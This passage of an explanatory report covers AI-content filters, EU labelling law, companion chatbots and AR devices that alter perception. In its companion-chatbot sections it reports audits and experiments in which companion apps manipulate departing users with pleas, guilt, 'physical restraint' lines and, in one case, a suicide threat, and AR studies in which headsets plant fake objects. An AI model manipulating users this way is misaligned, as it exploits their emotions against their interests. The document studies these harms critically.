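People can also check a suspicious picture themselves, but this takes effort and often fails. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose tools generate images, video or sound. Seven had none, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all of its own images (Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Checking text is harder for ordinary readers. In early December, Anthropic still offered its watermark detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and to some business customers (Anthropic's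 *How Claude marks AI-generated content*).

### What platforms let people hide

Pinterest offers one of the more direct controls. Users can ask to see fewer AI images in particular categories, such as home décor. Social Media Today points out that the setting works only when Pinterest's system recognises a picture as AI-made. Users can also reject individual pictures. In 404 Media's *Pinterest is drowning in a sea of AI slop and auto-moderation*, the artist Eva Toorenent says this cleared most AI images from her board but took a lot of time.

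TikTok announced a similar control in November 2025, by which time people had uploaded more than 1.3 billion AI videos to the app. According to TechSpot, it is a slider with five levels, next to the sliders for topics such as dance and pets. TikTok (2025) said that the setting was meant to tailor the feed "rather than removing or replacing content". Someone who chooses the lowest level is therefore only requesting less AI content, and cannot check how much the ranking system has reduced it.

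*YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) reports that YouTube had no way to block AI content in November 2026. One workaround was a paid subscription, which removes all advertisements, including AI-made ones. When the technology site The Verge asked Meta, Google, TikTok and Spotify whether they planned to let people filter out labelled AI content, none announced a filter. The Verge's writer also tried the settings on Pinterest and the art site DeviantArt, and still saw many posts that looked AI-made (AI Directory's *Platforms label AI content but lack filters to hide it*).

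Snapchat took a different approach in July 2026, when it said it would stop recommending AI-made videos to anyone in Spotlight, its public video feed (Bell (2026), in *Snapchat is cracking down on AI slop in Spotlight*). Users don't have to find a setting, so low uptake isn't a problem. However, people who enjoy AI videos will no longer be recommended them either, and the company could reverse the policy at any time. The policy also still depends on Snapchat recognising which videos are AI-made.

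### A filter at work on 1,000 posts

Suppose AI made 300 of the 1,000 posts in someone's feed. A detector catches 90 percent of the AI posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the human ones. Filtering out the flagged posts hides 270 AI posts and 35 human posts, leaving 695 posts, of which 30 are AI-made. The table shows what happens if the detector catches fewer AI posts but flags just as many human ones.

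| Share of AI posts caught | AI posts hidden | Human posts hidden | AI posts among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 270 | 35 | 30 of 695 (4 percent) |
| 50 percent | 150 | 35 | 150 of 815 (18 percent) |
| 26 percent, as in the GPTZero test | 78 | 35 | 222 of 887 (25 percent) |

Without a filter the share would be 30 percent, so the weakest detector hardly helps. Even the detector that catches half the AI posts may do harm, because people who turn on a filter are likely to assume that whatever remains is human. They may look less carefully at the 150 AI posts that got through than they would have without the filter.

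A filter that relies on labels would hide few human posts but miss more AI posts. At TikTok's labeling rate in the March audit, about 200 of the 900 remaining posts would be AI-made. At Instagram's rate, it would be about 257 of 957.

Wrongly flagging human posts matters most where AI content is rare. If only 30 of the 1,000 posts were AI-made, the best detector in the table would hide 27 of them and about 49 human posts, so nearly two thirds of what it hid would be human work. A filter that suits a feed full of AI pictures could work badly on a small forum where nearly everyone writes their own posts.

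Detector errors can also distort estimates of how much AI content there is. *Can social media platforms survive the flood of AI content?* (Hutchinson, July 2026) reported an estimate by the company behind Pangram that 41 percent of LinkedIn posts showed signs of AI generation. The true share would be about 42 percent if the company's detector had the error rates of the best one in the table, but 80 percent if it caught only half of AI posts. "Signs of AI" could also include a post that someone wrote and then asked a chatbot to tidy up. A study by the video software company Kapwing found that low-quality AI content made up more than 20 percent of the YouTube videos shown to new users, according to AIChief. YouTube has no information about new users' preferences, so this figure may not reflect an established user's feed.

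### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, now requires companies that provide AI systems to put machine-readable marks in the text, images, sound and video their systems generate, and to make that output detectable. Organisations that use AI systems professionally must visibly label deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, sound or video of existing people, places or events. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

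These duties began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, so it is too early to know how well the marks work in practice. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how to comply. One section covers marking by providers, and the other covers labels, for which it offers an optional EU icon. Search Engine Journal reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that accepted the provider section. In 2024, OpenAI had dropped a plan to watermark text after a survey found that almost 30 percent of ChatGPT users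 would use it less if its text were watermarked. A law that binds all providers reduces the risk of losing users this way, since they can't easily avoid the watermark by switching to a competitor.

Each company's watermark has its own key, so a platform would have to run a separate check for every company to find all marked text. The code requires the companies' detectors to work together from 2 February 2027 (PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products*). That would make a general filter much more practical.

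Nobody has to build a filter for AI-made content. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a platform that only hosts other people's content has no duties under Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks on AI content and help people detect it. Private individuals don't have to label AI content they make for personal purposes either, even a deepfake they post on social media.

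Suppose a man generates a realistic video of a flooded town for fun and posts it. The company whose tool he used must mark the file, but he doesn't have to label it, and Article 50 doesn't require the platform to read the mark or tell anyone about it. The largest platforms may have to act under the Digital Services Act if such videos threaten elections or public debate, and the Commission expects the marks to help them do so. Neither the company's duty to mark the file nor the platforms' duty to act gives a legal claim to a user who simply doesn't want AI videos.

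Requiring large platforms to keep the marks and let users hide marked content would be the most useful addition for a right to leave AI mediation. This is a modest demand, because the marks will already be there. It would also make labels more useful, since knowing that AI had written a message barely reduced its effect in the persuasion experiment with labelled messages. Someone who wants to avoid that influence is better off not seeing the message.

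### When a person and an AI both write

Many texts are part human and part AI writing. The Commission's guidelines exempt "standard editing", including translation and grammar correction, from marking. Summaries need a mark, as does rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning.

A watermark can't reflect these distinctions. When Claude corrects a few commas, nearly all the words are still the author's, and there may be too little watermarked text for a detector to find. When Claude translates, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a watermark even though the law doesn't require one. Anthropic acknowledges that a watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

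If a Korean doctor writes an article about her own patients and has Claude translate it into English, a filter that looks for watermarks would hide it. A newspaper could publish an article drafted entirely by AI without a visible label if an editor had checked the facts and the paper took responsibility. A filter that looks for labels would let it through. This exemption from labelling makes sense as a way to keep errors out of the news, because a named editor answers for them. It doesn't help someone who wants to avoid AI's influence, since the AI may still have chosen what the article emphasises.

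Labels that describe what the AI did, such as "translated" or "drafted", would serve readers better than a single "made with AI" label. Authors would have to supply them, because watermarks and statistical detectors cannot reliably show how the AI was used. Neither labels nor detectors can filter out an idea that someone read in an AI answer and repeated in their own words.

### People wrongly flagged

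In the example, the filter hid 35 human posts, and the people who made them may never learn why fewer people saw their work. These mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly, because a detector that reacts to style will tend to flag the same people repeatedly. With an even spread, someone who posted 100 times a year would have about five posts hidden, but some of the people flagged repeatedly could lose most of their audience.

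Text watermarks may particularly stigmatise non-native English speakers, many of whom use AI to improve their English. Even an accurate watermark could lead readers to dismiss ideas that are entirely the writer's own. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) cites this possible stigma as one reason OpenAI gave for hesitating to watermark text.

Visual artists face a similar problem. Both Meta and YouTube have put AI labels on work whose makers said they had used no AI, and 404 Media describes an artist, Zakuga, trying to get an "AI modified" label removed on Pinterest. Such labels can hurt artists. Uuk reports that Walter Pasquarelli, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. This evidence is compatible with the persuasion experiment, because people may skip labelled posts in a feed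 and still be persuaded by those they read.

Pinterest lets creators appeal against a wrong label, according to Neowin's *Pinterest's new AI tool allows users to tune down AI-generated content*. Appeals are a necessary safeguard, but most of a post's readers may have moved on before anyone decides. It is also hard for creators to prove that they didn't use AI. A painter may have kept sketches, but someone who typed a paragraph straight into the app has no such evidence.

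A filter could avoid some of this harm by hiding only posts that carry a watermark or signed data, and adding a warning to posts flagged only by a statistical detector. It could also leave a line in the feed wherever it hides a post, so that the user could open the post and notice if the filter kept hiding a friend's posts.

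## Ending a conversation with a companion chatbot

Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI offer friendship, romance or emotional support. People seek them out, whereas filters deal with AI content that people didn't ask for. Anyone can leave by closing the app, but many people say goodbye first, and the chatbot often responds by urging them to stay.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

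De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for goodbyes in three collections of chatbot conversations. Goodbyes appeared in about 12 percent of conversations in two of the collections and 23 percent in the third. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and the share exceeded half among some of the longest. An app can therefore detect when many of its most engaged users are about to leave.

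The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and sent a standard goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers read 200 replies from each app and marked those that used emotional pressure to keep the user talking. The share was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, sent no such replies.

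The study's best-known figure, 37 percent, is the average for the five apps other than Flourish, and including Flourish would lower it to 31 percent. The paper's summary calls the goodbyes real, although the researchers supplied them. This matters little for judging the apps' replies. But every conversation was new and short, so the audit doesn't show how an app responds when someone who has used it for a year says goodbye.

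To test whether such replies work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Wording in the experiment | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
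|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | None | "Goodbye and take care" | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Leaving too soon | 34 percent | "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Hurt at being left | 21 percent | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressure to answer | 20 percent | "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hint of something to come | 16 percent | "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
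| Physical restraint | 13 percent | "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 |

Another 3 percent of manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, a tactic the experiment didn't test. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies used more than one tactic.

The paper reports that manipulative farewells raised engagement "by up to 14×". That figure counts messages sent after the chatbot hinted at something to come, and it makes the effect sound larger than it is because people who received a neutral farewell sent almost none. The hint kept people in the app 82 seconds longer. If it worked every time, someone who says goodbye once a day would spend about eight more hours a year in the app. The experiment doesn't show whether it would, because each person said goodbye only once, on the researchers' instructions, to a chatbot they had just met.

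### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Participants reported how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they felt when they read the chatbot's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger was linked to sending more messages but not to staying longer, which fits short retorts such as "You can't stop me". Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. There would be less to object to if people had stayed because they were enjoying themselves.

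A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the hint, which worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left enjoyment at about 57, which is good evidence that people stayed without expecting to enjoy the chat more. The evidence that curiosity and anger made people stay is weaker, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, and people rated their feelings only after the chat had ended.

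People may reply to a chatbot's manipulative farewell more out of politeness than anger. The researchers read a sample of 250 conversations in which people had written back after such a farewell. About 43 percent answered politely, 31 percent showed curiosity and 15 percent reacted negatively. Three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. One person, after several pleas from the chatbot, replied, "You take care of yourself too". A button that ends the chat without a reply would help people like this, who seem to feel that it would be rude to just leave.

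The hint is hard to defend on Graff's account of acting for one's own reasons, because it implies that the chatbot has something worth hearing when it probably had nothing in particular to tell. It is also the tactic that companies have least reason to give up. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average ratings out of 100 were 74 for physical restraint, 70 for hurt at being left, 46 for a neutral farewell and 43 for the hint. Competition might drive out clingy chatbots, but the most effective tactic would probably remain in use.

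Outsiders don't know whether companies design these replies or the models learn them in training. A rule against them would work better if, like the EU's rule on obstructive design, it didn't require proof of intent.

### Audits and interviews from 2026

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested five companion apps, only one of which, Replika, had been in the earlier audit. They told each companion they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion replied, "Wait, please don't go!" The Replika and Linky companions asked for an explanation. HiWaifu's reply was slightly reproachful but ended with the character walking away. Paradot sent a picture of its character with a blank expression.

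These replies fit the earlier findings but are weak evidence of how often each app behaves this way, because the researchers sent only one such message per app. If an app manipulates 31 percent of the time, as Replika did in 2025, a single test has a 69 percent chance of missing it.

Rauh and colleagues found in their audit that four of the five apps gave unclear information about how to unsubscribe. Ending a conversation also does little to help a user leave if the app starts another one an hour later. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off required changing at least four settings on two screens.

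For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. One woman tried to break up with a possessive chatbot on Character.AI that another user had modelled on a mentally ill character from a book. It replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a person, but the message frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship.

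Another participant's companion would block her after an argument. Winning it back used up her free messages, so she had to pay to continue. Chen and Hiniker call such designs relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning interfaces that benefit the company by using people's impulse to look after a relationship. The participants' accounts show that pressure to stay can begin long before the user says goodbye, as when a companion asks a new question after every answer or says it is worried that the user will lose interest. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common these experiences are.

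Some developers may soon routinely test how companion chatbots respond when a user wants to leave. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety evaluation for AI companions, includes a conversation that tests this. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite passed by letting the user go without pressure.

### What the laws require

Of three prominent companion chatbot laws, only China's protects the act of leaving. Five government bodies issued its Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they cover services that simulate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. They do not cover ordinary customer service bots or work assistants, and they probably do not cover foreign providers.

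Article 19 requires providers to offer a convenient way to exit. When a user asks to leave by button, voice or typed keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. Article 8 also bans emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests.

California and New York rely on disclosure and reminders. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to remind users to take breaks if they know those users are minors. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) applies to users of any age but requires only a notice that they aren't communicating with a human. Both states also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

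| Law | Duty to let users leave | Reminders during use | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | All users, about time spent, every two hours; extra pop-ups for users who show signs of dependence | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or an order to stop the service |
| California | No | Known minors, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, at least every three hours | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
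| New York | No | All users, that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |

The gap in California's law is surprising because the California Legislature's analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), gives the bill's purpose as addressing "the emotional manipulation risks posed by companion chatbots". An earlier version would have required regular independent audits, which might have caught manipulative farewells, but the final law doesn't require them.

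Reminders would have done little for the people in the farewell experiments. They already knew they were talking to an AI, and the hint worked on them after five minutes, long before a two-hour or three-hour reminder would appear. Someone who chats for 90 minutes every evening might never see a reminder, apart from New York's notice at the start.

In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin Yanyan (2026) of Fudan University compares the two American laws with a draft of the Chinese one and traces the contrast to different views of the user. The American laws treat users as rational people who can decide for themselves once warned, while the Chinese approach treats them as vulnerable. On the narrow question of farewells, the experiments favour the Chinese view. But a duty to let people leave is also consistent with trusting users to decide, since it only enforces a decision they have already made.

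Pressing an exit button clearly counts as asking to leave. Saying "I'm going to head off now" might count too, but Article 19 doesn't list the phrases a company has to recognise. If ordinary goodbyes count, a companion could presumably still reply "Sleep well", since that doesn't delay the user, but "Before you go" would be harder to justify.

Ending the conversation at once could be dangerous when the person saying goodbye is suicidal. The Chinese measures require providers to step in when a user's life appears to be at risk and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. A company could do that, and show a crisis line, without intervening every time a user says goodbye.

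### Enforcement so far

New York's attorney general enforces the state's law, and users can't sue under it, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Three days of violations there could cost a company more than the largest Chinese fine. For a large Chinese company, losing the service altogether is a more serious threat than the fine. California's law lets people sue only if they can show that a violation injured them, and because it has no rule on exits, a manipulative farewell alone wouldn't give them a case.

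Regulators have also acted under older laws, though not over farewells. In 2025, the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's law, noted that the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into seven technology companies over possible harm from chatbots to children and teenagers. Italy fined Replika €5 million over privacy. The closest precedent involves the dating-app company Match Group, which had used notifications that someone liked a user to sell subscriptions. Chen and Hiniker report that it is now under a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. Similar orders could address the unclear cancellation that Rauh and colleagues found, without a new AI law.

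### Do reminders hurt lonely people?

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, defended the reminders by arguing that people start to treat a chatbot as human even when they know it isn't. Bores said that regular interruptions disrupt growing emotional attachment (BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025)).

The objection to these reminders is that the attachment may do some good. In separate research, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduces loneliness, apparently because people feel heard. Someone describing a bereavement may not welcome a reminder that they are talking to a machine. This is a particular risk with China's rule, which directs extra pop-ups at people who seem dependent. They may need the reminder most, but they are also the most likely to find it painful.

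The experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks and became less lonely suggests the opposite. Both results could be right if a chat relieves loneliness for an evening while the habit of chatting takes time away from friends. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which, for some groups, AI companions drew time and energy away from other relationships. But the people who gave up AI weren't chosen for being attached to a companion, so their experience is a poor guide to how a deeply attached user would feel.

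The content of a reminder probably matters more than whether there is one. People seldom learn anything new from being told that a chatbot isn't human. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that he and his companion both "knew" she was virtual, yet he still felt that she existed. People are more likely to learn something from being told how long they have spent chatting, since those in the phone experiment underestimated their own use. China's two-hour reminder is therefore better designed than New York's notice and less likely to hurt people.

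None of the three laws requires adults to take a break. A compulsory break would be harder to defend, because people who feel controlled tend to resist, as some did when a chatbot tried to stop them from leaving. Adults could instead choose how often a reminder appears, or ask in advance for the app to close at midnight. The case for fixed limits is stronger for children, and China requires providers to offer time limits in a special mode for minors.

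In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the Chinese measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose also considering mental condition. This could spare some people a badly timed interruption. But the company would have to judge its users' mental health from their private conversations, and many people would object to that more than to a pop-up.

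### What attached users lose

Emotional dependence makes leaving a companion chatbot painful even when the exit button works. Most of the evidence comes from cases in which a company changed or withdrew a companion. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users felt betrayed and grieved the change as their companion's death, according to research described in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026).

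A similar case involved ChatGPT, a general assistant. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced its default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5. Some users had treated GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and they called its successors "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that the backlash led OpenAI to restore the old model temporarily for paying users. The company later announced that developers would lose access to it in February 2026. Companion chatbot laws that exclude general assistants could fail to cover attachments like these.

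A user who leaves one companion for another loses a shared history and a familiar manner. The Chinese measures give users the right to copy and delete their chat records, according to a translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. Copying the records would preserve the history, much as data portability preserves old posts, but a new chatbot with the same records might still seem unfamiliar. Providers must also give notice before they shut down a service, which gives users a chance to say goodbye, or announce the closure promptly if they can't give notice.

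These cases probably make choosing to leave seem more painful than it is. They come largely from people who were upset enough to post online about a loss that a company had imposed on them. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study across several platforms, notes earlier findings that people's reactions depend partly on how much control they feel they have. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of online companion communities, found that clearly final endings that users started themselves helped them reach closure. People who thought the company had caused a reversible change often got stuck trying to bring the old companion back. The difference may be partly because people who end things themselves are already less attached.

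Leaving by choice can still be hard. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt this. Another tried to leave an app called Kindroid and went back because the characters' moving faces seemed so lifelike. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a loop in which a companion's constant presence makes people rely on it more emotionally, and this reliance leads them to keep it present. If so, leaving gets harder with time, and an exit would help most in the first weeks.

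### Chatbots that make leaving easier

The simplest proposals would remove the pressure to stay. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully, stop adding a question to every reply and never become more intimate than the user wants. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, adds that conversations should be able to end naturally and that users should control what a chatbot remembers. It also advises against implying that the AI has needs the user must meet, which would rule out the plea "I need you!" at any point in a conversation.

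A more ambitious idea is to design companions that gradually make themselves less necessary. Over several months, a companion could shorten its replies, send fewer unprompted messages and encourage the user to take some conversations to a friend. *"Death" of a Chatbot* similarly suggests that people could carry the social skills they practise with a companion into their human relationships. In the German phone trial, the benefits of cutting down outlasted those of stopping, which gives a little support for a gradual approach. But phones aren't companions, and a chatbot that became slightly colder every week could feel like a long rejection. Such a plan should start only if the user asks for it, and the user should be able to see what it will lead to.

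Companies that earn more when people talk more have little reason to make leaving easy. In the 2025 audit, the only app without manipulative farewells was also the only one that sold no premium extras, which may not be a coincidence. A single wellness app isn't enough to prove that the business model made the difference, but it does show that a companion chatbot can let people leave without manipulating them.

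Regulators could check this cheaply by repeating that audit. They would send each app a few hundred goodbyes, including some from accounts with months of history, and publish the share of replies that tried to keep the user. If none of the replies to 200 goodbyes is manipulative, as with Flourish, the true rate is unlikely to be above 1.5 percent.

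## Glasses and earphones that alter what a person sees and hears

AI in glasses and earphones can change how a person sees or hears the street or friend in front of them. The person may mistake an altered object for a real one, whereas people using a companion chatbot know where its words come from. Few people yet own a device that can make such changes convincingly, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories.

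### From camera to eye

These devices alter a scene in three steps. Cameras and microphones capture it, and a model interprets the recording, for example by finding a sign and reading its words. The device then changes what the wearer sees or hears. It can add something, such as an arrow on the pavement, remove an object, or replace one thing with another, such as a Japanese sign with an English one.

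*ShadAR* (2026) describes an experimental system that changes how the wearer's surroundings look on request. It runs on Meta's Quest 3, a headset that covers the eyes and shows the room on a screen. Meta doesn't let other developers edit that picture, so the researchers turned it off and drew their own from one of the outer cameras. Software detects the objects in the picture, and a shader, a small program that sets the colour of each pixel, then alters it. The result looks flat because Meta gives apps only one camera at a time. Meta's restrictions make outside apps less convincing at changing how a room looks, but Meta itself is exempt from them.

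See-through glasses let light from the room reach the eye and add an image on top. They can cover a sign with a brighter one but can't easily make the original vanish.

### What is on sale

Most smart glasses on sale in late 2026 only add information. Warby Parker began taking preorders on 12 November for glasses it developed with Samsung and Google. They have no display (Rojas, 2026, *Warby Parker sets November 12 preorder date for smart glasses*). A camera and microphones send what the wearer sees and hears through a phone to Google's Gemini model, which answers through speakers.

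Snap's Specs add pictures to a see-through view. They cost $2,195 and have a four-hour battery (Popa, 2026, *Snap launches its AR glasses at $2,195 as a consumer product*). The pictures appear only within a 51-degree field of view, so much of what the wearer sees is unaltered.

In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026), the engineer Louis Rosenberg distinguishes annotating a view from augmenting reality. A floating caption is only an annotation, because nobody takes it for part of the street, while a virtual chair augments reality if the wearer's brain accepts it as part of the room. That acceptance depends more on consistency than on fine detail. In early experiments, a delay of just 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could spoil the effect. Rosenberg counts the Quest 3 and Apple's Vision Pro headsets as the first consumer devices to meet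 this standard.

Earphones already alter what people hear. Ordinary noise cancelling does this without AI, by playing an inverted copy of the incoming sound wave. Selective hearing, such as keeping a companion's voice while suppressing engine noise, requires an AI model to distinguish the sounds.

Live translation replaces the speaker's words, at least for a listener who doesn't know the language. Apple's AirPods 5, announced in September, offer it along with stronger noise cancelling (Henderson, 2026, *Apple AirPods 5 are even more pro than ever*). *I Tested AirPods' Live Translation In Japan* (Jewiss, 2026) reported that the translation was neither perfect nor instant but made no embarrassing mistakes. A traveller will usually notice a translation that makes no sense, but a plausible mistake, such as the wrong platform number, is much harder to catch.

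### Fake blocks, logos and obstacles

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed experiment on altered surroundings, reported in *Is It Real?*. They asked 26 people to do four everyday tasks in a Vision Pro headset and told them the purpose was to evaluate helpful apps. Each app also secretly added or disguised objects.

| Task | What the headset added | What people did | What they noticed |
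|---|---|---|---|
| Building with blocks | Three copies of real blocks, which started an advertisement when touched | All 26 touched a copy | 22 mistook at least one copy for a real block |
| Tidying a desk | Flowers on a bin, pens in a water cup and fruit in a file tray | 22 gave up looking for the bin, 17 for the cup and 7 for the tray | 11 knew the flowers were virtual but assumed the whole pot was too |
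| Choosing products | Logos, patterns and slogans on identical goods | The additions influenced 22 or 23 people in each of three choices | Many knew the additions were virtual |
| Walking between tasks | A wet-floor sign, a folding table and a stack of boxes | 23 walked around at least one | Only 3 thought the obstacles were real |

Wang and colleagues report success rates of 85 to 100 percent, but these rates measure different things. The 100 percent rate includes people who touched a block out of curiosity. The shopping result is the weakest, since nobody spent real money and the goods in each pair differed only in price and decoration. Even so, 19 people preferred the more expensive shirt, which had a virtual Nike logo.

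In the walking test, 20 people avoided obstacles they had recognised as virtual. One explained that an obstacle "might be hiding something real underneath". This was a sensible precaution, but it means that virtual objects can change where people walk even when people know the objects are virtual. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the most successful manipulations were the hardest to detect, which they based on ratings of how plausible each scene felt.

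No participant initially explained the strange events as deliberate deception. The cover story probably contributed, because people testing a new app expect bugs. Being busy may also have played a part. In a pilot for *Just stop doing everything for now!* (2025), a study of shared mixed reality, participants were too anxious to finish on time to notice the manipulations.

In *SwitchAR*, Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer (2025) replaced a headset's entire live camera picture with a 3D reconstruction of the same surroundings, which software can change freely. None of the 20 participants noticed the switch, and only one noticed the manipulation that followed. Even after the researchers told them about the manipulation, participants couldn't detect the switch on another run.

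These are small studies in controlled rooms. Altered road signs and safety warnings could do more harm, but *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (2025) notes that researchers have not yet fully explored how they affect behaviour.

### An off switch, a mark and a second look

Taking the device off is quick and ends all of its mediation at once, which few other exits do. But someone whose smart glasses hold their prescription lenses would have blurred sight without them. heise online's *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality* describes a possible "reality button" that would hide every overlay immediately. The button should be a physical control that cuts off the display, because software that can draw a fake table could also display a false message that the overlays are off.

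Such a button would turn see-through glasses into ordinary ones. On a headset with a screen, turning off the display would leave the wearer unable to see, so the button would have to show a plain camera picture instead. Earphones block some sound even when they are off, so they would need a setting that plays outside sound without selecting from it.

A visible mark would let people keep the device on and still know what it had added. Rosenberg suggests that sponsored objects should glow or shimmer. This is a good rule for advertisements, but it doesn't cover removals, which leave no object to mark. For those, the device could draw a faint outline where it has hidden something, or keep a list of what it has hidden.

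People may well want some things removed from view. In *FocusAdapt* (2026), participants arranged a room and assembled blocks faster, and with less mental effort, when there was less clutter. But they wanted to control what a system removed, and to keep some objects that were irrelevant to the task but mattered to them.

Marks also spoil films and games, and in Wang and colleagues' study, 18 of 26 participants preferred cues that depend on the situation to permanent ones. Marks don't remove the influence of what they mark, either. People walked around obstacles they knew were virtual, much as messages labelled as AI-made still persuaded readers.

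The third requirement is a way to compare the altered scene with the original. Wang and colleagues propose a "reality verification mode" that bypasses anything apps have drawn. The bypass matters because, as *SwitchAR* shows, an app could present a reconstruction as the untouched view. The mode would still depend on the headset's maker, so anyone who distrusts the maker would have to lift the headset. Touch was the most reliable check in the experiment, but people cannot use it to check a road sign across a junction.

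Software could also look for manipulations automatically. heise online reports that one detector caught almost 89 percent of them in a test dataset. Wang and colleagues report that another took about 9.6 seconds, during which a person walking at normal speed covers about 13 metres.

A button or a comparison mode works only if people think to use it, and the participants had no suspicion that would have led them to. The device could therefore offer the comparison unprompted when a decision matters. For example, the headset could show the shirt without the logo before someone paid for it. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, in which the operating system intervenes before consequential actions.

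Even people who can stop using these devices completely will still remember what they saw and heard through them. In a memory test that Wang and colleagues cite, people wrongly remembered nearly 20 percent of virtual items as real. *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion* (Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic, 2025) proposes a method for testing whether visual marks reduce such mistakes. If they do, that would be a strong reason to use them even where they don't change behaviour at the time.

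### When a person needs the device

Some people rely on their earphones to hear, so removing them is much more than an inconvenience. American regulators have cleared AirPods Pro as a hearing aid for mild to moderate hearing loss (Palmer, *The Same Airpods Blamed for Hearing Loss Can Now Help With Screening*, 2026). The feature reached several Canadian provinces in October (MobileSyrup, *Apple AirPods hearing aid feature now live in several provinces*, 2026). A woman who uses her earphones as hearing aids and takes them out at a pharmacy counter to escape AI mediation may not hear how many tablets to take.

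Someone who wears a hearing device needs a way to stop it from choosing which voices she hears while it keeps making everything louder. This would bring back background noise, which can make speech harder to follow, so she should be able to switch quickly between the two settings.

Translation is harder to separate, because the AI's version is the only one the listener understands. The device could keep the original recording so that the listener could later check an important passage, such as a medical diagnosis or the terms of a tenancy agreement, with a human interpreter or another company's software. However, the speaker might object to being recorded.

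Many people without a hearing loss or a language barrier could also come to depend on these devices. O'Hagan, Gugenheimer and colleagues predict in *Augmenting People, Places & Media* (2023) that the devices will become so useful that people will be unable to opt out of them, as with smartphones today. Rosenberg likewise expects people without AI glasses to be at a disadvantage. Both forecasts concern a product that most people have never worn, but smartphones are a reasonable precedent. If the forecasts are right, being able to switch the devices off will protect people only if shops and public offices still serve those who do.

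### People in someone else's view

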